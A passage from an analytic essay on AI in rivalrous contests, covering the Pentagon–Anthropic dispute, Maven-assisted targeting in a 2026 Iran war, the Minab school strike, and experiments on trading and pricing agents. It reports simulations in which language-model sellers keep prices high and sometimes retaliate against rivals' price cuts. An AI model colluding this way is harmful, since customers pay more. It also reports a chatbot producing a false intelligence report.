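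Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing also raises the risk of catastrophe for the racer, even if it wins. A hurried AGI might escape control, a malicious group might seize it, or a country that expected to lose might start a war to prevent it. They also doubt that the first state to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals.

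If the added danger cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5, each state would do better to hold back as long as it expected its rival to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible, partly because a state's own behavior affects what its opponent does. American politicians have encouraged the expectation that the United States will race. The government's AI Action Plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, and a congressional commission had already recommended a program like the Manhattan Project. Even so, the two philosophers didn't think a race to AGI had begun.

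Their argument is weaker for the everyday uses of AI that Goertzel and Gawdat complain about. It works because a catastrophe, defined as something comparable to at least 100 million deaths, would also harm the winner. An advertiser or a general using today's AI runs little risk of that, since most of the harm falls on other people, so these contests stay closer to the original payoffs, where each side uses the AI whatever the other does.

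### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Developers might still refuse to supply AI for such contests. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused part of what the Pentagon wanted. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened in detail.

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 the military's terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses", and in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording into all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. Its chief executive,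 Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had written surveillance laws without AI in mind.

The Pentagon's objection was mostly about authority. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the military. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception. Few generals would accept that in a war. Americans can also vote out a president but not Anthropic's leaders.

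On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He made the label official a few days later, under a law Congress had passed to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems.

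Rival companies soon began to take Anthropic's place. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. At the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the AI portal for which the Pentagon had wanted an unrestricted Claude, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. By September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. But some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in a brief included in the court records in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of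 War*.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws against it, and the courts disagreed. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism and had given the company no chance to respond first. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but not to impose such broad penalties. The judge doubted that officials feared sabotage, since Michael was still negotiating a contract with the company, and writing "I think we are very close here," the day after Hegseth signed the designation.

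On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling put every defense contractor at risk, according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but it had not agreed when he wrote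 on November 20. At the start of December 2026 the Pentagon could therefore still keep Claude out of its work, despite the ruling in California.

### Who decides what AI is for

After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon changed suppliers and lost little of its access to AI. A developer can deny AI to a customer only if no one else will supply it. Refusing also put Anthropic's business at risk, and the company told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But Anthropic survived, and parts of the government kept working with it. By April, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Companies that abstain do face pressure, but in this case it was much weaker than the all-or-nothing competition in Alexander's essay.

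Even before the break, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits. It could not see how the military used Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model it had delivered. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes stop it. The military version only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. Commercial users therefore faced stronger technical limits than the military did. For the most powerful customers, the direction premise is close to true, because they control the AI once they have it.

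A state also has more power over a supplier than an ordinary customer does. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government unhappy with Claude could simply not buy it. A bank could have done no more than that, because it can't order thousands of other companies to stop dealing with a supplier or threaten to compel the supplier to sell. But different parts of the state didn't act together. The president banned the company, some agencies kept working with it, and two courts reached opposite conclusions. A developer in a country without independent courts would have had much less room to refuse.

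The case is better evidence that people direct AI to do harm than that rivalry drives them to. Autonomous weapons are for use against an enemy, but mass surveillance of Americans would turn AI on the state's own citizens, who aren't its rivals. People who control AI can therefore do harm with it even when they have no rival.

A model can also limit how it is used by refusing requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The appeals court's majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might build in such refusals on purpose. The California court noted that the Pentagon tests every new model before using it and had not explained why those tests would miss hidden biases. An army could use the same tests to reject any model that disobeys, including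 the kind Gawdat hopes for, which would refuse a general's order.

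## Warfare: faster targeting and the search for superiority

Military strength is the clearest example of a positional good, because an army exists mainly to beat or deter particular opponents. If two neighboring countries both double their number of tanks, they end up poorer and no safer from each other. Some capabilities are useful regardless of what the neighbors have, such as a navy's ability to chase pirates or deliver food after an earthquake.

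War is negative-sum. Suppose two countries fight over a $10 billion oil field that they could have split. Each spends $8 billion, and the shelling destroys half the field. Not counting the dead, the winner ends up $3 billion poorer and the loser $8 billion poorer, when each could have been $5 billion richer. In real wars the winner does sometimes come out ahead, and a country that drives off an invader may think any sacrifice was worthwhile, but the two sides together still lose.

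### From sensor to strike

Armies call the steps from finding a target to hitting it the kill chain, and AI can now help with most of them. Drones, satellites, radar and intercepted messages produce far more material than analysts can review. Computer vision software, trained to recognize objects in images, picks out vehicles and people. Other software combines the sources, tracks vehicles across cameras, works out people's daily routines and proposes targets. It can also suggest an aircraft or missile for each target. An officer reviews the proposal, a crew carries out the strike, and analysts then assess what it destroyed and whom it killed.

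When AI speeds up the early steps of targeting, reviewers have less time for each target. Suppose two officers each work 12 hours a day. If analysts propose 40 targets a day, the officers can spend 36 minutes on each one. If AI proposes 1,000, they have less than a minute and a half. To keep the reviews at 36 minutes, the army would need another 48 officers, but saving staff was one of the reasons for buying the AI. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the time for review is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. He also warns that when machines do so much of the work of combining intelligence, a single design flaw can have very large effects.

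The main American system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) traces the program back to its first use in Iraq and Syria in December 2017. Google was the original technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts all the feeds on one screen. By 2026 it combined hundreds of intelligence sources and used Anthropic's Claude as an extra reasoning layer, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel.

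Project Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and at times less than 10%, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of reporting by the news site The Intercept, takes these figures from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

Even a correct detection can lead to a bad strike, because detecting a vehicle doesn't establish who is in it. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi writes that the vehicle was carrying three friends home from work at an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected his claim.

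In 2026 the deputy defense secretary told Pentagon leaders that Maven would become a program of record, which secures its place across the military. American allies use similar tools. Israel has had its own targeting systems, Gospel and Lavender, for years. The Washington Institute notes reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used something like Maven to help Saudi Arabia find Houthi targets in Yemen.

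International law may not catch up soon. In November 2026, diplomats at a United Nations conference were deciding whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny explains that such a treaty wouldn't cover Maven, because the UN's definition requires one system to both select a target and strike it, and Maven leaves the strike to people, however little time they have to think.

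### The order for an "AI-first" force

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth sent the Pentagon's leaders a six-page strategy for what the administration now calls the Department of War (2026). He ordered them to build an "AI-first" fighting force and described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He also told them to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment".

Hegseth set up seven lead projects. One develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". A third tests new ways of fighting with and against AI, and a fourth builds simulations. Others cover office work, including one to give AI models to all three million of the department's personnel.

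The rest of the strategy is mostly about removing delays. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers", alongside contracting and hiring rules, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Officials must report how quickly they deploy AI, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of it face a budget review. He also ordered contracts to include the "any lawful use" wording at the center of the dispute with Anthropic. Hegseth asked for measures of "mission impact" as well as speed, but the six-page strategy doesn't mention civilian casualties.

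Hegseth's memorandum is very direct evidence for the rivalry premise, because in it a leader of the world's best-funded military told his staff that the purpose was to stay ahead of adversaries. Officials exaggerate in strategy documents to get a bureaucracy moving, though, and an order to hurry doesn't prove that anyone hurried. Hegseth also wanted to update AI systems "faster than the enemy can adapt", which implies that the enemy will adapt. If so, the Pentagon is in a long contest where no lead lasts, and rivals waste the most in such contests, according to the contest models. Chinese generals can also read the memorandum, which gives them a reason to speed up.

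### The war with Iran

The biggest test so far began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was among the dead. O'Connor writes that the number of targets struck had reached 13,000 after one month, while The Washington Institute gives the same figure for 38 days. On either count, the average after the first day was between 300 and 450 targets a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

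Claude was part of Maven even though, the day before the war, Trump had ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. In June the administration defended one of Elon Musk's data centers in court by disclosing that it had also used his company's model, Grok, to enable strikes on Iran, as Akram-Boshar (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*.

By July Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted". But in late November Iran, with Khamenei's son in charge, was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that braved the Strait of Hormuz, which it had effectively blockaded. Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's losses in the November elections.

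Whether the campaign failed depends partly on its aims. Cooper said that American forces had met their military objectives in under 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. Turse (2026) judged in June, in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump’s Failed Iran War Objectives*, that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. Both could be right if the military objectives were narrower than the president's, but the attacks on tankers are hard to reconcile with Cooper's claim. Arquilla (2026) concluded in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power had failed yet again, even with AI's help.

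The United States had overwhelming firepower in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but did not win a clear victory, and O'Connor compares Cooper's empty target list to remarks by American leaders during the wars in Korea and Afghanistan. AI may simply have brought commanders to this old problem sooner. Feldstein thinks it could also make the problem worse, because leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

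AI's effect on the outcome of the war is unknown, because nobody can rerun the war without it. The war is also a poor example of cancellation in the strict sense, because Iran didn't respond to Maven with a comparable system of its own. Nor was Iran discouraged, as the weaker side is in the simple contest model. It competed by frightening the owners of oil tankers, which didn't require finding 13,000 targets.

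### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other reports range from 150 to 175 dead, including at least 123 children (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*).

The military opened an inquiry in March, but by late November it had not published the findings. It had also delayed a review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

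*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on American media, gives the fullest account of the errors that Pentagon investigators say led to the strike on an Iranian elementary school. American intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

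Erfan blames AI in his headline, but his article lists overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. None of these accounts establishes that AI chose the school. A team working with paper maps would have started from the same wrong entry. AI seems to have contributed false confidence, since some people assumed the software was making a check that nobody was making. With more than 1,000 targets that day, they can't have had much time to find that out. In Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, a Ukrainian drone developer called this a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

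The strike was an accident that did not benefit the United States, so it resembles the danger of rushing unreliable systems into use more than the deliberate harm that Goertzel and Gawdat criticize. The two problems overlap here because the rivalry that makes an army want AI also pushes it to deploy AI quickly.

### Airwars on Maven in Somalia

One accident isn't enough to show whether AI makes bombing more or less deadly for civilians. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, looked for an answer in Somalia, where the United States has long fought the militant group al-Shabaab. It compared the strikes it had recorded in the two years before and after Maven's software arrived at an air base there in December 2017. The figures come from Bot Mutiny, except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from the first two rows.

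| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| **Strikes attributed to US forces** | 64 | 153 |
| **Civilians killed (minimum)** | 25 | 79 |
| **Deaths per strike** | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| **Strikes with reported civilian harm** | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

About 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths came from more strikes, and about 19 from deadlier ones. If strikes had remained as deadly as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians.

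Maven may not have caused either change. In March 2017 Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Commanders had needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, but now needed only reasonable certainty, as Brian Castner explained on Democracy Now!. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The looser rules began nine months before Maven, so they also affected part of the "before" period, which makes the comparison even less reliable. There was no comparison country without Maven, and the Pentagon doesn't disclose which strikes used it.

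The headline of Shabibi's version of the study for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is true but could lead readers to a conclusion the data can't support. The more careful subtitle says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This finding is still useful because Maven's supporters say it does both.

Only the military could provide better data, and it rarely has. After some American strikes in Iraq, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify the targets. Airwars describes this as the first public statement of its kind about individual strikes. The military later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. In Somalia the information has become worse. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026)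 reports that the US had acknowledged 106 strikes there between January and December 3, 2026, but that its Africa Command had stopped publishing casualty estimates the year before.

### The Chinese ship

AI can also mislead an army about whom to fight. In the spring of 2026, during the Iran war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after receiving an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The report was false, according to four anonymous sources cited in Lillis and Cohen's CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

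Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and sent the report around the military. Armed personnel were getting ready and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and discovered the error.

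The second use of AI may have been as damaging as the first. Officers are used to trusting reports in that format because they once took a fair amount of work to produce, but AI made it possible to produce the format without that work.

CNN couldn't find out what the ship was actually carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported that Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. One of the sources said the intelligence report "almost started a war", but nobody can verify that, since China might only have protested. The final check worked, but only just in time. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces a passage of CNN's story in which officials justify adopting AI so quickly by saying the US must not fall behind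 in case it one day has to fight China.

### Drones in Ukraine

Neither Iran nor al-Shabaab is known to have had anything like Maven. The war in Ukraine is a better place to look for advantages cancelling out, because both sides had similar technology and could copy each other.

After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, both armies came to rely on small, cheap drones that a pilot steers into a target using video from the drone's camera. Each side learned to jam the other's radio signals, so both began flying drones on long fiber-optic cables instead of radio links. They also added software that keeps a drone on its target over the last stretch if the pilot loses contact. To stop drones, soldiers hung nets over roads, fired shotguns and sent up other drones to ram them.

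In a made-up example of such a cycle, it takes ten drones to destroy a truck. Jamming raises that to forty. Cables bring it back down to ten, but double the cost of each drone. Every step made sense to the people who took it, yet the truck is as vulnerable as it was at the start and costs twice as much to destroy.

Much of this isn't AI, since human pilots steered most of the drones. But it follows the pattern that the cancellation premise predicts, and an army that stopped adapting would have lost badly. Software that guides a drone when its signal fails is one more step in that pattern.

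That last point makes Ukraine a difficult example for anyone who thinks these contests are pointless. The advantages cancel out when the two armies are considered together, but for a country invaded by a larger neighbor, canceling out that neighbor's strength is the whole purpose, so Ukraine's drones were worth having even without giving it superiority.

### The case for military AI

Supporters of military AI say it can make bombing more precise, and Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven was critical to protecting civilians in wartime. Many civilians die when someone misidentifies a building or a vehicle, and better information should prevent some of those mistakes. But total deaths also depend on the number of strikes. If AI cut civilian deaths from 0.4 to 0.2 per strike, but its speed led the army to go from 100 strikes to 300, deaths would rise from 40 to 60. They would fall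 only if the army didn't increase its strikes so much, or if the extra strikes ended the war early, which they didn't do in Iran.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, thinks AI could help if armies wanted it to. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. An AI that copies what the military already does will repeat those errors faster. A tool could instead search for signs that a target has become a school, and at Minab that evidence was in another database. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, "so they don't get them". He worries more about whether anyone checks the results afterwards than about whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

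The clearest benefit so far is defensive. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that AI had cut the time to get threat information to pilots over Iran from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A crew warned that quickly can try to avoid a missile. But safer crews can also fly more raids, so protecting them can increase the danger to people on the ground.

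Deterrence is harder to measure. If strong forces prevent a war, both sides are better off, and spending that looks wasteful may have kept the peace for decades. Studies of Somalia or Iran could not find this benefit because they cover only places where fighting happened. The 2026 war is not evidence for or against deterrence, since the country with the more advanced AI was the attacker.

Finally, some wars must be won. During the Second World War, British codebreakers used some of the first electronic computers to read German messages. They were using intelligence to help kill people, but few people now wish they had worked on something else. The simple contest model treats the rivals as interchangeable, so the total is the same whoever wins. But the outcome of a war against a conqueror matters enormously to millions of people, including many outside the fighting.

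But every government thinks its own wars are of this kind. Iran's ambassador told the UN Security Council that technology must serve "exclusively peaceful purposes" while his country's forces were firing on oil tankers. An AI company that wants to arm only the right side has to decide which side that is, and the Pentagon has made clear that it won't let suppliers make that decision.

### Does better targeting cancel out?

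The war in Ukraine supports the cancellation premise fairly directly, but only for the two armies. The war in Iran suggests that extra capability can also be wasted when one side has a huge lead in finding targets but something else decides the war. In both wars, people outside the contest suffered much of the harm, and they would have even if one army had gained a lasting advantage.

Extending any of this to superintelligence is risky. In 2026 AI mostly sped up staff work for people who had already decided to fight. Feldstein complained that targeting systems don't address whether more strikes lead to victory, but a superintelligence could. It might have predicted the blockade and advised Trump against the war, or found terms that Iran would have accepted. It might also have found a way to win that no human general could think of, such as disabling every Iranian launcher without firing a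 shot. We can't tell which of these is more likely from the record of systems that pick out trucks in drone footage.

Good advice from a superintelligence would help only if someone acted on it. The Pentagon's own analysts had recorded in 2019, without a superintelligence, that the site in Minab had become a school.

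## Profit: trading, pricing, selling and litigation

The argument fits business less well than war, because a firm can profit by making something better or cheaper, which need not hurt anyone. Competition can even pass the gains on to customers. Suppose two furniture makers sell the same table for $120, and AI cuts the cost of making it from $100 to $80. If they compete hard, both end up charging $100 and earning the same $20 per table as before. Their advantages cancel out, as the cancellation premise predicts, but every buyer saves $20.

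Firms can also profit without producing anything that people want. In his 1990 essay *Entrepreneurship: Productive, Unproductive, and Destructive*, the economist William Baumol argued that every society has ambitious and inventive people, and that its rules largely determine what they do. In ancient Rome, a respectable man could get rich from land, moneylending or politics, but trade and industry were considered beneath him, so talented Romans mostly avoided them. Baumol's examples of unproductive activities in his own time included litigation, takeovers and tax avoidance.

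His distinction suggests testing any profitable use of AI by asking who, apart from the firm and its suppliers, would be worse off if the firm stopped using it. Buyers would pay more for tables if the furniture makers gave up their AI, but nobody else would be worse off if a firm gave up AI that only moves money from others to itself. Most businesses make some of their money each way.

### Races to trade on the same news

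The best-measured example of profit without production comes from stock trading. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell shares in a fund at £100.00. Prices jump in Chicago, and the fund is now worth £100.03. The firm wants to cancel its offer, and its rivals want to buy before it can. They all have the same news and know what to do about it. But the exchange's computer handles one message at a time, so whoever's message arrives first gets the three pence. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

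Ordinary exchange records leave out failed orders, so they show the winning trade but not the race for it. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic for nine weeks in the fall of 2015, including the messages that arrived too late. The 100 largest stocks averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about a fifth of all trading in those stocks.

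Other investors pay for this, because a firm that expects to lose some races protects itself by offering everyone slightly worse prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimated the cost at about 0.005% of the value traded, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. They calculated that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year was at stake in stock markets worldwide.

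The $5 billion is the prize, and whatever firms spend to win it is waste. They have built microwave links, laid cables across oceans and rented space on the roofs of exchanges. In the simple contest model, six equal rivals would spend five-sixths of the prize, or about $4.2 billion. In London the top six firms won 82% of the races, but they weren't equal, and they may have kept more of the money than the model predicts.

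The same firms also help ordinary investors by making standing offers to buy and sell shares. Trading became much cheaper when computers replaced people on trading floors, though most of the improvement came in the 1990s and early 2000s. Ordinary investors gain little from the firms' races to trade first, since hardly anyone needs a price to be correct five microseconds sooner.

Exchanges could end the speed races between traders by changing their rules. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews the best-known proposal, which is to collect all the orders that arrive within a short interval and fill them together at one price in an auction. Firms would then gain nothing by arriving a microsecond earlier and would have to compete on price, but no new price could form between auctions. When Taiwan's exchange switched from frequent auctions to continuous trading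 in 2020, small and medium-sized stocks became easier to trade and their prices became more accurate. However, fast traders received a disproportionate share of the benefits, and individual investors in smaller companies had bigger losses.

The London data are from 2015, so they are weak evidence about modern AI. A smarter machine wouldn't gain much in such a race unless it was also faster, because everyone already knows the right move. Being smarter helps more when the news is hard to interpret.

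### AI traders that hold back

Suppose two traders both know that a share is worth more than its current price. Buying pushes the price up, so the more they buy, the less they make on each share. If both hold back, the price stays too low for longer and they earn more in total, at the expense of whoever sells to them. In a standard two-trader model, the two trade about a quarter less when they collude than when they compete, and earn an eighth more.

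In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put AI traders into a simulated market. The traders used reinforcement learning, trying different actions and repeating the profitable ones. They came to earn profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or intent. Some did so by reacting to price movements that suggested a rival was trading too aggressively. Others permanently stopped trading aggressively after bad luck made them lose money doing it.

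The paper calls this collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asked how there could be secret agreements without agreements. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, offer some support for this objection. They ran similar learning programs, then copied the market and forced one trader to trade harder in the copy. In their main setting, the rival did not react, and the trader forced to trade harder made money. So the programs were earning cartel-like profits without enforcing a cartel. GPT-5.5, a much more capable model, traded at almost exactly the competitive level.

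People on the other side of these trades would lose the same amount whatever economists call the practice, but it isn't clear that anyone is losing money this way yet. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, notes that most of the evidence comes from simulations and that few studies observe such agents together in a live market.

AI traders could also do harm by failing together. Suppose ten banks use ten different AI models, and each model has a 1% chance each year of wrongly selling everything. There is about a 10% chance that at least one bank will do it, but almost no chance that they all will. If the ten banks use the same model and it has one hidden fault, there is a 1% chance that all ten will sell at once. The average number of failures is the same, but the second case could crash the market. A bank that picks the best model for itself has little reason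 to care whether its competitors have picked the same one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) works through the mathematics and argues that no amount of monitoring removes the shared risk, so regulators would have to limit how many institutions depend on one model. The paper uses illustrative numbers and doesn't estimate how likely such a crash is.

### Prices that stay high

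The danger of letting AI set prices is that sellers will stop competing. Unlike rival armies, they would then waste nothing on fighting each other, and their customers would pay higher prices.

Suppose 1,000 people buy a product for $10 that costs $8 to make. The sellers' AIs raise the price to $12.20, and 100 people stop buying. The sellers' profit rises from $2,000 to $3,780. The 900 remaining customers pay an extra $1,980, and the 100 who stopped buying lose perhaps another $110 in benefit. In total, customers lose about $2,090 and sellers gain $1,780. Most of the customers' loss is a transfer to the sellers, and the remaining $310 or so is value that nobody gets.

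Economists first showed that this could happen by accident in programs that use a simple method called Q-learning. Such a program keeps a running score for each price in each situation, tries prices at random, and gradually settles on those with the best scores. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues had these programs set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. After a long time, the programs learned to answer a price cut with cuts of their own for several rounds. This made cutting prices unprofitable, so prices stayed high. Few firms could have used these programs, because they needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them.

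Language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 control of two competing firms for 300 rounds. In each round the model received recent prices and its own sales, profits and notes. Its instructions said to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation or retaliation. Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. Profits came close to a monopolist's when the instructions stressed profit a second time, and were lower when they mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales. The researchers later got similar results with GPT-5.2.

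The models' notes often included warnings against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues reran the simulation from an earlier round, replacing the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices.

Tran and Yu looked for punishment as well as warnings. In copies of the market, they forced one seller to cut its price by 10% and watched whether the other retaliated, as a real cartel requires. Of nine language-model sellers they tested without extra training, only GPT-5.2 retaliated. Most of the others, including some that had written about price wars, followed fixed rules and responded little to their rival. One small model charged so much that it earned only 13% of the competitive profit.

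High prices can last longer when a seller retaliates against competitors than when it overcharges by mistake. One smarter competitor can easily undercut a mistaken seller and offer customers a lower price, but undercutting a seller that retaliates is much harder. The only model that retaliated was also one of the more capable ones, which is a little worrying, although one model isn't enough to show a trend and only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel.

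High prices also depend on who else is in the market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports pricing experiments with DeepSeek-R1, an open model, that changed one factor at a time.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Two that aim for long-run profit** | 22% |
| **One long-run, one short-run** | 10% |
| **One with more data on rivals' prices than the other** | 7% |
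| **One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning** | 8% |
| **One larger model, one smaller** | 21% |
| **Three that aim for long-run profit** | 36% |
| **Four** | 11% |
| **Five** | 3% |

With five sellers or two very different programs, most of the problem disappeared. The result for three sellers suggests that not every new competitor lowers prices. A difference in model size didn't help customers either, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

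How a firm sets up its AI also affects whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, which should force prices down almost to cost. Models that saw every past price and chose a new one each round could still keep prices high. But prices fell toward the competitive level when the models instead saw a summary of results and chose a range of prices for the next 25 rounds. A regulator who read only the models' instructions would therefore miss part of the cause of high prices.

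Reading the models' reasoning isn't enough either. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which the model whose stated reasoning best matched its behavior still kept prices above the competitive level. High prices alone don't prove collusion, since language models can also be bad at trading. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) put language models in a classic auction experiment in which human traders reliably reach the competitive price, and the models didn't fully reach it under any condition.

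There is less evidence from real markets than from experiments. Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted AI pricing tools. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues that found pricing algorithms raised margins only where every local competitor had adopted them, which fits the experimental results well. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than other firms. But markups can also grow because costs fall or because the AI charges each customer closer to the most they would pay.

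Pricing complicates the rivalry premise, because customers are worse off when firms' AIs stop competing with each other. Competition law mostly targets agreements between people, so it may not cover programs that stop competing without one. The US Justice Department has at least warned companies that "the model did it" is no defense.

### Lawsuits and loopholes

AI should make legal work cheaper, since so much of it is reading and writing. Clients' bills are more likely to fall when they have no opponent. A will or a simple lease needs a set amount of work, so when AI does half of it, the client can keep the savings. In a lawsuit, the amount of work depends on what the other side does, so the savings may go into more work instead.

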